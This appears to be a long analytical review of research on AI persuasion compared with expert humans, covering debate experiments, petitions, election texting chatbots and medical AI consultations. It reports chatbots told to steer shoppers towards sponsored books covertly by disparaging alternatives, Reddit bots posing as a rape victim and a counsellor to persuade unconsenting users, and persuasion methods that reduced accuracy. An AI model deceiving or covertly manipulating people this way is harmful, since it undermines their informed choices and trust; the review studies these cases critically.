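The leading explanation is that AI gave people more information. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. AI averaged 294 words per reply and began responding in under a second. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

To test this explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write more like a debater by delaying its replies by about 92 seconds and limiting its messages to an average of about 51 words. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit daily to reach that average. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation. Its persuasive effect dropped by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

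Listeners' ratings fit the explanation. They rated the limited AI nearly 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and the limited AI seemed more human. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims per conversation changed minds more. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a person or a machine made no reliable difference.

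The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 per conversation to about 4.6. The limited AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have led the debaters by around 3 points. Their claims were evidently more persuasive on average, perhaps because the debaters chose better ones or responded more closely to what the listener had said. The experiment also limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

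Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changed minds. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. People have little chance to check 37 claims in a 14-minute chat, so a false claim probably persuades them as well as a true one until somebody corrects it.

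### Does faster writing count as superhuman skill?

Hackenburg (2026) was already using the word "superhuman" for this research before the results were published. His March talk at Cambridge, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, had the subtitle "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion".

There is a good case for using the word "superintelligence". The listener doesn't care how long the persuader took to type. Speed is a real advantage, since at the debaters' pace of 54 words every 95 seconds, a 294-word reply would take more than eight minutes, and the six replies of a typical conversation would take over fifty. But even someone who could type infinitely fast would need to know hundreds of facts about ten policies and choose the ones that answered the listener's objection. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*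 attributes the result to the range of the AI's knowledge as well as its speed.

The case against starts from the limited AI, which only tied with the debaters despite having the same knowledge and judgement as the full version. If it were better at choosing what to say, this should have shown up when both sides had about fifty words. Humans can also increase their output without becoming more skilful. The researchers disabled pasting, which stopped the human persuaders from using a chatbot but also from using paragraphs they had prepared. The debaters had weeks of notice and could have written detailed answers to the twenty most common objections. In ordinary life, a campaigner can paste such answers into a chat or have three colleagues drafting replies. Nobody has tested how much of AI's lead would remain if the human persuaders could do the same.

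Both arguments seem right, but about different claims. The full AI was better than these experts at changing minds in an unrestricted text chat. But the experiments don't support the claim that AI is a more skilful persuader, word for word, than a well-prepared champion. They suggest the two are about equal, which is still remarkable. The debaters who tied with the limited AI had gone through two rounds of preparation. Judging by the paper's figures, they would have been nearly 2 points behind it before the coaching. An advantage in text chat is also far from Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which would be fast at everything.

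Techdirt argues that AI will probably become even more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving. But its replies already begin in under a second, and after that the listener's reading speed sets the limit. Going from 12 claims to 37, roughly a threefold increase, added 4.2 points. The paper's data fit a pattern in which each threefold increase adds about the same amount, so another 4.2 points would take well over 100 claims in one conversation, and few listeners would read them all. Further gains would have to come from better claims or better judgement about the listener, and the limited AI showed no clear advantage over the debaters in either.

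### Could a human who wasn't tested beat it?

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters appear both before and after coaching. None exceeded AI's 13.9 points in the pooled data, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. Because of the method used, these estimates are much weaker evidence than they seem that no human comes close to AI.

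The researchers estimated each person's persuasiveness using an empirical Bayes method, which moves individual estimates towards the group average. They did this because a debater in the first experiment held only about 18 conversations, so luck could easily move their average by several points. The adjustment is larger when the group's members seem to differ little in skill. This sensibly reduces the risk of mistaking luck for talent, but if the method underestimates how much people differ, it will also hide real talent.

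For the elite debaters, the statistical model first estimated the spread in skill at zero, which would mean that a semifinalist and a world champion were equally persuasive, so the researchers used a standard deviation of 0.7 points instead. If individual listeners' shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points, apart from any difference between persuaders, the method would keep only about 4% of the difference between a debater's results and the group's average. A debater whose listeners moved 10 points further than average would be rated only 0.4 points better than average. This fits the published figures, in which the highest estimate, 9.9 points, is only 0.2 above the coached group's average. The small spread is therefore largely why none of the 318 estimates reached AI's level.

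So the answer depends on whether 0.7 is right. The table uses the best-of-N calculation to give the expected score of the best person in a group of N people like the coached debaters. Those debaters averaged 9.7 points, and AI scored about 13.8 in the same experiment.

| Spread of skill (points) | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1 million | Share who would beat AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.1 | About 1 in 400 million |
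| 1.0 | 12.9 | 14.6 | About 1 in 48,000 |
| 1.5 | 14.6 | 17.0 | About 1 in 320 |
| 2.0 | 16.2 | 19.4 | About 1 in 50 |

If the spread is 0.7 points, AI would beat even the best of a million coached debaters, but at 0.85 the best of them would match it. There aren't a million elite debaters in the world, so the column for 1,000 is more realistic, and there the best human would match AI at a spread of about 1.3. AI's average lead is also uncertain and could be as small as 2.5 points, in which case a smaller spread would be enough for the best humans to match it.

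The experiments can't rule out a spread of that size. On the same assumption about listeners, if the debaters' true spread were 1.5 points, an experiment with 56 debaters and 18 conversations each would produce an estimate of zero about one time in five. There are also hints that people differ by more than 0.7 points. The tournament winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople. The top tenth of a bell curve average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so even if the tournament picked exactly the most persuasive tenth, the spread would have to be about 1.4 points to produce that difference. Some of the difference may have come from practice or better pay. But the paper also estimates a 0.09% chance that a new tournament winner would beat AI, which corresponds to a spread of nearly 2 points among tournament winners. Top debaters may differ less than this, but it would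 be surprising if they were almost equally persuasive.

When the researchers checked their result without pulling the estimates together, 3 of the 318 estimates were above AI's by a statistically significant margin. The paper notes that chance would produce about 16, but that assumes every persuader was exactly as good as AI. They were between 4 and 8 points worse on average, so chance alone should have produced about one, or none. Three is a weak hint that a few people were much better than their group, but it could still be luck. No individual result was strong enough to identify a person who beats AI.

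The estimates make it unlikely that many people like these could beat AI in this kind of conversation, but they can't rule out that someone could. To find out, researchers would need to pick the most promising persuaders and test them again for much longer. Measuring one person's effect to within a point either way would take about 900 conversations, or over 200 hours at 14 minutes each. This is feasible for a few people, and it would be far more informative than testing another large group with 20 conversations each.

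### Other persuaders and other listeners

The calculation also applies only to people like those tested. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited no salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and the best persuader alive may well be one of these. Competitive debating rewards speakers for winning over trained judges with well-organised arguments, which is a different skill from working out why a customer is hesitating. A politician would also lose much of their advantage in an anonymous chat, because listeners wouldn't know who was talking.

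The listeners may have been more patient than most people, which would have helped AI. They earned about £12 an hour, and people who are paid to have a conversation will probably read a 294-word message from a stranger. Someone who gets the same message on a phone while waiting for a bus may stop after the first line, and then the debater's 54 words could do better. AI's lead came from the amount it wrote, so its results depend more on listeners' patience than the human persuaders' results do.

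Text also suits AI, since 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud and a listener can interrupt. But being seen and heard might help human persuaders less than one would expect. The paper cites large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and in which adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. None of these studies compared a human with an AI, so we don't know how the champions would do face to face with a listener, against a machine that could only talk.

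## Does the persuasive advantage hold outside experiments?

Nobody has shown that AI's lead over expert persuaders holds outside experiments, but the evidence that it disappears there is weaker than some commentators suggest. In experiments with petitions, purchases and elections, AI changed what people did or how they said they would vote, though none of them compared AI with human persuaders. In the 2026 US midterms, few of the voters who got a text from a campaign's chatbot talked to it. This shows that it is hard to start a conversation, but it is very little evidence about whether AI or an expert would be more persuasive once the conversation has started.

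### Petitions, purchases and votes

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant chatted for about seven minutes with a leading AI model, which tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform or facial recognition. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and submitting the form. AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

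The methods that changed the most opinions differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight methods for increasing support for the petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it (16.2 points). Letting the model choose freely among all the methods produced the most signatures (23.7 points). Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did.

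Hackenburg and Hewitt's team found no significant correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. The correlation across the eight methods was 0.18, but with so few methods the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the two effects might still be closely related. The result for factual information matters more for comparing AI with experts. AI seems to have changed opinions more than the debaters did because it supplied more facts, and if facts do less to make people act, that advantage may not extend to voting or volunteering. But AI also beat canvassers at raising small donations, so its advantage isn't limited to opinions.

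In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would have landed on a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

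| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

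The chat window made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. Much of the persuasion seems to have come from making the other books less appealing. The chatbot described them flatly or added warnings, and the more it did this, the more likely people were to choose a sponsored book. Participants couldn't easily check what it told them, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere.

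Participants could then swap their book for one dollar. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between people the chatbot had steered and people who had chosen more freely. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. But the average book cost $7.40, so most participants can't have cared much about any of the choices. Steering someone between two books they would swap for a dollar is probably much easier than selling them a car they don't want.

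Lin and colleagues published a higher-stakes experiment in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and had each talk to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that, in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of support, and the pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts are larger than political advertisements usually produce, and the conversations took only about six minutes.

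Participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, so the effect didn't depend on hiding this. In all three countries, however, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The experiment also measured what people said about the candidates, not how they voted. The Spokesman-Review quotes a Trump supporter who wrote after the chat that "i might just vote her instead", but people who say this to a chatbot may well vote as they always have. According to the newspaper, campaigns will also struggle to get sceptical voters to talk to a chatbot at all.

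### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuaders on r/ChangeMyView, the forum OpenAI used for its own test, and the experiment became public in 2025. Their bots replied to posts under invented identities, and the researchers measured whether the original posters awarded them deltas for changing their minds. Linch, relying on press coverage, reports that the bots ranked at the 98th percentile of real users.

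The bots posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The users had not agreed to take part in an experiment. *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025) reports that Reddit threatened legal action, that the preliminary abstract disappeared from the internet, and that the university said the findings would not be published.

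The researchers withdrew the work for ethical reasons, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the figures are wrong. But no reviewer has published a check of the figures, and a percentile is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers ranked the users. If most users had never earned a delta, an account could rank far above the median after only a few successes. Even if the percentile is right, about one user in fifty did at least as well as the bots, so it doesn't show that the bots were better than the best humans.

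The lies also make the comparison with people less fair, because a bot can claim to be a victim in one thread and a counsellor in the next, while an honest person can draw only on their own life. Linch considers the experiment unethical but says the lying also makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to persuade for bad ends will let it lie too. This is a good point about the danger, but it means the result applies to a persuader that is free to say anything, and some of its success may have come from false testimony that a human could also have invented.

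A common objection to laboratory results is that the listeners are paid. Nobody paid the users in this experiment to read the bots' replies, but they had posted an opinion on a forum where people go to have their views challenged, so the bots didn't have to win their attention.

### Advertisements and text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms had to attract their own audiences. Tadepalli reports that they spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and that they admitted the ads weren't very effective. Republicans did badly in the elections, although they accounted for about 90% of the reported spending.

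These ads are weak evidence of how well AI persuades in conversation. When a campaign generates a video, AI mainly replaces the camera crew and the actors, and the ad still can't answer a viewer's questions. Ordinary political ads also have small effects, so AI-generated ones could be just as good and still change very few votes. They would be better evidence against the claim that AI makes every kind of political message more powerful, but the experiments with debaters didn't test that claim.

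The text-message chatbots are closer to the experiments. A campaign or its supplier gives a model speeches and policy documents, texts a list of voters, and lets the model answer anyone who replies. CBS News describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, and Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots for campaigns. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to support Chris Taylor among voters the group had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The campaigns and firms themselves supplied all the figures.

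| Who sent the texts | Texts sent or people texted | Conversations or replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | About 400 | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts | Over 1.1 million | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, all clients | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 | About 1.2% |

Firms can present these numbers more favourably. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Vector's Marty Santalucia says about 5% to 10% of people respond, well above the rate in the table. He may be counting people who answer once and then stop, or who reply only after several texts.

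Santalucia told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply to the chatbot stay for at least an hour. Tadepalli presents this figure and the 1.7% together as a failure, as if both came from one campaign, but the 1.7% is Parsi's figure and the other is Vector's. An hour is about four times as long as the typical conversation in the contest with experts, and these people weren't being paid. If Santalucia is right, the chatbots get few replies but are quite good at keeping the people who do reply.

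Something other than the AI may explain the low reply rate. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. The rate then depends on the human's opening line and on how people feel about political texts. One voter in Cleveland told KERA News that she gets up to five a day and is "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, says that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. We can't tell whether AI does worse than people, because none of these reports gives the reply rate for human volunteers who texted similar lists.

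The campaign chatbots also differ from the AI that beat the debaters, which wrote long messages full of facts. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, has its bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, and it restricts them to material that the campaign has supplied. Vector trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, a method of sympathetic questioning. In the 2025 study of 19 models, that method did worse than simply telling a model to be persuasive. Campaigns may have good reasons for these choices, since few people want a 300-word text from a stranger and a chatbot that makes things up could hurt the candidate. But the choices give up much of the AI's throughput, and without that advantage AI only tied with the debaters.

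Earlier campaign experiments are even weaker evidence. The Social Science Research Council lists three 2024 presidential candidates who offered voters chatbot versions of themselves (Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.) and a Pennsylvania candidate who used a synthetic robocaller. All four lost, but the three presidential candidates were long shots who would probably have lost anyway.

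### Influence operations

Governments and their contractors also use AI to influence people, and they have fewer scruples than a congressional campaign. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models. OpenAI rated the five operations in the report on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. Many of the operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

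This is decent evidence that these operations failed, but they failed to reach an audience, so their persuasiveness wasn't tested. The scale measures reach, so a post that would convince everyone who read it still gets a low score if nobody reads it. The report also dates from 2024 and covers only operations that OpenAI caught. An operation that held private conversations with a few hundred carefully chosen people might escape notice, although one that reached millions would be hard to hide.

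Tadepalli's other example is a network, uncovered by a watchdog called the Midas Project, of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. He may well be right, but this is a guess about the effect. A short social media post is also very different from a 14-minute conversation.

### Could election results reveal an effect of this size?

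Tadepalli's main evidence against AI persuasion is the election results. He argues that if AI campaigning worked, voters would have swung late towards the side that did most of it, and the polls would have partly missed that swing. Republicans bought most of the AI ads, so they should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Some arithmetic shows why this test can't detect the effect of the chatbots. Suppose a campaign texts every voter, 1.7% of them have a conversation, and each conversation makes the voter 4 percentage points more likely to choose the candidate. This is generous, because in the *Nature* experiment the 4 points were on a scale of support and no votes were measured. The candidate's share of the vote rises by

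0.017 × 4 ≈ 0.07 percentage points

and the margin over a single opponent rises by about 0.14 if the votes come from that opponent. A polling error of four points on the margin is nearly thirty times as large. In Wisconsin, where just over 10,000 people replied, the same assumption gives Taylor about 400 extra votes. That could decide a very close race, but nobody could see it by comparing the result with the polls.

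The direction of the polling error doesn't show whether AI changed votes either. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, but several of the chatbots in the news reports worked for Democrats or for candidates they favoured. Any voters whom AI persuaded before the last polls would already have been counted in those polls, so they wouldn't have produced a surprise on election day. The results do rule out a huge late swing towards Republicans that nothing else cancelled out. One might expect roughly that result if AI could persuade almost anyone of anything and had reached almost everyone, but it had not reached that many people.

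A controlled trial would be much more informative. If a campaign texted a random half of its list and compared how the two halves voted, it would need over eight million voters in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 points. A far better design would randomise the people who reply, giving some a persuasive conversation and others a neutral one. About 2,500 people in each group would then be enough to detect an effect of 4 points. Vector has already had more than ten times that many conversations. To test whether AI has an advantage over people, a third group would have to talk to trained human canvassers.

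### Is getting a hearing part of the skill?

Tadepalli and Linch both think that the experiments exaggerate what AI can do in the world, but they reach that view differently.

Linch defines persuasion very broadly, including even grabbing attention and inventing ideologies. He estimates that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional, the two lowest tiers on his four-tier scale. The top tier requires a system to be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways. The experiments suggest that AI is at the upper end of his estimated range or above it, but he gives more weight to his overall impression that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world.

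Linch's placement is reasonable as an average, but it doesn't measure any particular skill. A system could be far better than the median professional at arguing about pensions by text and far worse than the median human at making a friend, and an average would hide both facts. Low impact may mean that AI persuades badly, that few people have used it for persuasion, or that they have used it clumsily. The campaign reports support the second and third explanations more than the first. Linch says it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current systems are.

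Tadepalli argues that people in an experiment have volunteered their attention, while a real canvasser has to win it first. He also thinks that people who sign up for such a study don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The experimenters' data fit this second claim less well, since AI's lead over people was larger among listeners who disagreed with the policy at the start (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement, against 3.7 at the 75th). But someone can disagree with a policy without feeling strongly about it, so the data don't settle whether he is right.

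The experimenters largely agree with Tadepalli about attention. Hackenburg and colleagues write that great persuasive ability "does not imply limitless reach", and that their conditions would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also cite work suggesting that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so exposure can matter more than skill in mass persuasion. The petition researchers also suspect that the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all. Tadepalli goes further, saying that persuasion in studies doesn't translate into the real world. The evidence shows only that it hasn't visibly done so yet, mostly because so few people paid attention to the messages.

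Listeners in the experiments gave their attention to the human persuaders too, so the comparison was fair for conversations that took place. But it left out getting people to talk in the first place, which may be what canvassers do best. Suppose a canvasser gets one person in ten (an invented figure) to stop and talk, and moves each of them by 7 points. That averages 0.7 points per person approached. A chatbot that moves people by 13 points but gets replies from only 1.7% averages 0.22. The canvasser is then about three times as effective per attempt, even though the chatbot is nearly twice as persuasive per conversation. The chatbot can still have a larger total effect, because a canvasser who knocked on 100 doors a day would need 230 days to try as many people as Parsi's campaign texted.

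Getting people to listen is part of persuasive skill when it depends on communication, such as choosing an opening sentence that makes a busy stranger curious. A claim that AI persuades better than the best humans in general should cover that skill. Having the stranger's phone number, or being their sister, is a form of access, and without access even a superb persuader would change nobody's mind. The experiments support the claim that AI has an advantage once a conversation is under way, and the campaign record doesn't refute it. But neither shows that AI is better at both getting people to listen and persuading them once they do.

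Sometimes people seek out the AI instead. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, and the chatbot in the bookshop experiment had the customer's full attention because it was helping them find something to read. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the 2026 midterms may be the first US elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. The newspaper describes a voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor and asked Claude how to vote. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race in detail and advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city councillor. She had asked for the advice and presumably read it all. Most campaigns can't expect that much attention. But Claude was helping her towards a goal she already had, and a well-informed friend might have given her the same advice.

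## Do AI systems advise and comfort people better than professionals do?

Google's medical AI has outscored primary care physicians on most measures in simulated consultations, first by text and in 2026 also by video. But in an Oxford trial, members of the public who asked chatbots about symptoms made no better choices than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge, because much of the relevant information in the models never reached them. People often rate AI's comforting messages as more caring than those written by humans, even experts, but they rate the same message lower if they believe a machine wrote it. These findings don't show that AI leaves people healthier than a good doctor or therapist would.

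### Consultations with actors

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that Google built to interview patients, diagnose them and explain what to do next. Tu, Palepu and colleagues trained it partly on conversations with itself (*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2024). AMIE played both the doctor and a patient with a given disease, then acted as a critic who knew the diagnosis and suggested improvements to the doctor's replies. The critic checked, among other things, that the doctor showed empathy and asked no more than two questions at a time.

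To test AMIE, actors played patients in 149 scenarios. They consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. It was no worse on the rest, and its diagnoses were more accurate. (These are the counts in the 2024 version; *Nature* published the study in 2025.)

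Physicians don't usually see patients by text chat, and Tu and colleagues warn that the physicians were unfamiliar with the format. A pilot in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) helps to show how much this mattered. AMIE and a group of physicians each handled the same 20 scenarios by text, voice and video, and a language model scored the consultations against a checklist written for each case. AMIE's score comes first in each cell.

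| Part of the checklist | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 78% / 58% | 78% / 78% | 82% / 73% |
| Observing and examining | 43% / 26% | 52% / 38% | 70% / 55% |
| Communicating and educating | 95% / 73% | 95% / 70% | 90% / 73% |
| Overall | 72% / 56% | 74% / 67% | 80% / 69% |

Typing evidently did handicap the physicians. Speaking instead raised their overall score by 11 points and AMIE's by only one, so AMIE's lead fell from 17 points to 7. Once they could speak, the physicians took a history as well as AMIE did. But their scores for communicating with and educating the patient hardly changed, so the format doesn't explain why those were lower than AMIE's. These figures are rough, since 20 scenarios leave a margin of error of about ten points on some scores. The scoring model also came from Gemini, the family of Google models that AMIE runs on, and may have given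 higher scores to answers in its own style.

The main study used human evaluators and 100 new scenarios. AMIE scored 83% on the case checklists, and ten physicians working by video scored 68%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the physicians' in 77%. The gap was especially wide in guiding patients through a physical examination (72% against 39%), such as by asking them to move a painful joint in front of the camera. The physicians tended to rely on questions instead. Being thorough raises a checklist score, though, and Nagda and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the extra examinations are worth the patient's time and effort.

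Faster writing seems to explain AI's lead over the debaters, but it can't explain this lead, because both sides spoke and their consultations lasted about the same time, 8.9 minutes for AMIE and 9.3 for the physicians. AMIE had the advantage of dividing the work among three programs, whereas a physician has to do it all at once. One program talked to the patient, a second tracked possible diagnoses and what to ask next, and a third watched and listened for signs such as a cough.

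Google's systems have improved quickly in this format. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), published three months earlier, physicians matched or outperformed an earlier audio-visual system in every domain, and some of the largest gaps were in perceived empathy and in checking that patients had understood. When Nagda and colleagues ran the earlier design in simulated consultations, its replies took 21 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 seconds for the new one. The long delay probably made it harder for the earlier design to seem warm.

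The video study still differed from an ordinary consultation. Because AMIE had no face, the physicians had to turn their cameras off, so the actors couldn't see them smile or make eye contact. The actors could probably recognize AMIE by its synthetic voice. The physicians were qualified and had an average of 4.5 years' experience after training, but they weren't the best doctors available. The share of physicians who would beat AMIE depends on how much their average checklist scores vary. If the standard deviation is 8 points, about 1 in 33 would score above AMIE's average, and if it is 5 points, about 1 in 740 would.

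### Real patients

Studies that use actors as patients can't show whether advice helps sick people. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE by text in the days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis among its suggestions in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%.

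Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the physicians' for overall quality, but they found the physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The comparison is hard to interpret because the physicians could examine the patient and had received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, which may have influenced some of their diagnoses. Every patient talked to AMIE first, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. It also didn't compare AMIE's bedside manner with the physicians'. The study therefore suggests that AMIE is roughly as good as physicians at diagnosis, for patients without a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint, but it doesn't show that AMIE is the better adviser.

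Advice from a chatbot can also affect a patient's later conversation with their doctor. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment, patients who had access to a chatbot before their visit said that communication with the doctor went less smoothly, and they were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. The doctors thought that the same patients were better prepared and communicated more clearly. Perhaps the chatbot gave patients more questions than a short appointment could answer, which could leave them better informed but less satisfied.

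### When the public asks the questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. For this Oxford trial, doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Each of 1,298 British adults imagined being the patient in one or two of them. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

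| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than people using the models | About as often as people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did.

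Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario, partly because users hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Users then had to pick out the good suggestions. A model suggested 2.2 possible conditions per conversation on average, of which only about a third were right, and the conditions in users' final answers were right only slightly more often (39%). So roughly a quarter of the scenarios were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and another third were lost between the model's suggestion and the user's answer.

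This is mainly a failure of communication, because the same models could name the condition when they had the facts. A doctor who suspects meningitis asks about a stiff neck even if the patient hasn't mentioned one. A good adviser knows what to ask and makes the important part of the answer stand out, and the models were poor at both. They could also be inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models also lacked knowledge or judgement about what the patient should do, since even with the whole scenario they chose the right course of action only 56% of the time.

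The participants weren't ill and were paid only £2.25, so they had little incentive to think hard about somebody else's symptoms. The trial also had no group that consulted a doctor, so it shows that chatbots failed to beat a search engine, but not how far behind a professional they were. Still, the results raise a doubt about tests with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results didn't predict where real people would struggle. AMIE's actors were people, but they had studied their scenarios and knew their symptoms thoroughly, while a worried person at home may not know which details matter.

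The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and it seems not to have been repeated with models from 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but they aren't sure that users would benefit. The closest recent evidence suggests that the problem can be partly fixed. *SymptomAI* (2026) reports a study that randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five AI agents. Agents that interviewed people about their symptoms before offering a diagnosis did substantially better than agents that let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do by default. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in which people rated a chatbot as more helpful and relevant when it asked about their circumstances first. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026),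 people who used a chatbot that took them through set steps before a doctor's appointment more often reported feeling prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used an ordinary chatbot.

These three studies mostly compare one chatbot with another. *SymptomAI* also compared its diagnoses with those of clinicians who had read the same conversations, and the AI's odds of being right were 2.56 times as high. But the clinicians couldn't ask the patients questions, the skill that the Oxford chatbots lacked. The patients also reported their own diagnoses, which may be wrong.

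Even correct advice helps only if people follow it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Those experiments measured what people intended to do, but someone with chest pain at two in the morning might follow whatever advice was available.

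### Who seems more caring

Researchers have often measured how caring a message looks to raters, which is easier than measuring whether a person feels comforted. AI tends to do well on this measure. *Directional AI Advice* cites a 2023 study in which raters preferred a chatbot's replies to health questions on social media over physicians' replies, including for empathy. The physicians were answering strangers online, presumably between other tasks, so these may not have been their best replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* compares AI with a stronger group, as its title indicates, but its evaluators were not the people who needed comforting.

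In the video study with AMIE, the physicians who evaluated the recordings gave AMIE a higher score for empathy than they gave the human physicians (82% against 71%). The actors who took part in the conversations saw no significant difference in empathy, and they leaned towards the human physicians for building rapport, though this could be due to chance. An observer can give credit for every sympathetic phrase, while someone in the conversation may notice that the phrases sound alike, or may just prefer a natural conversation.

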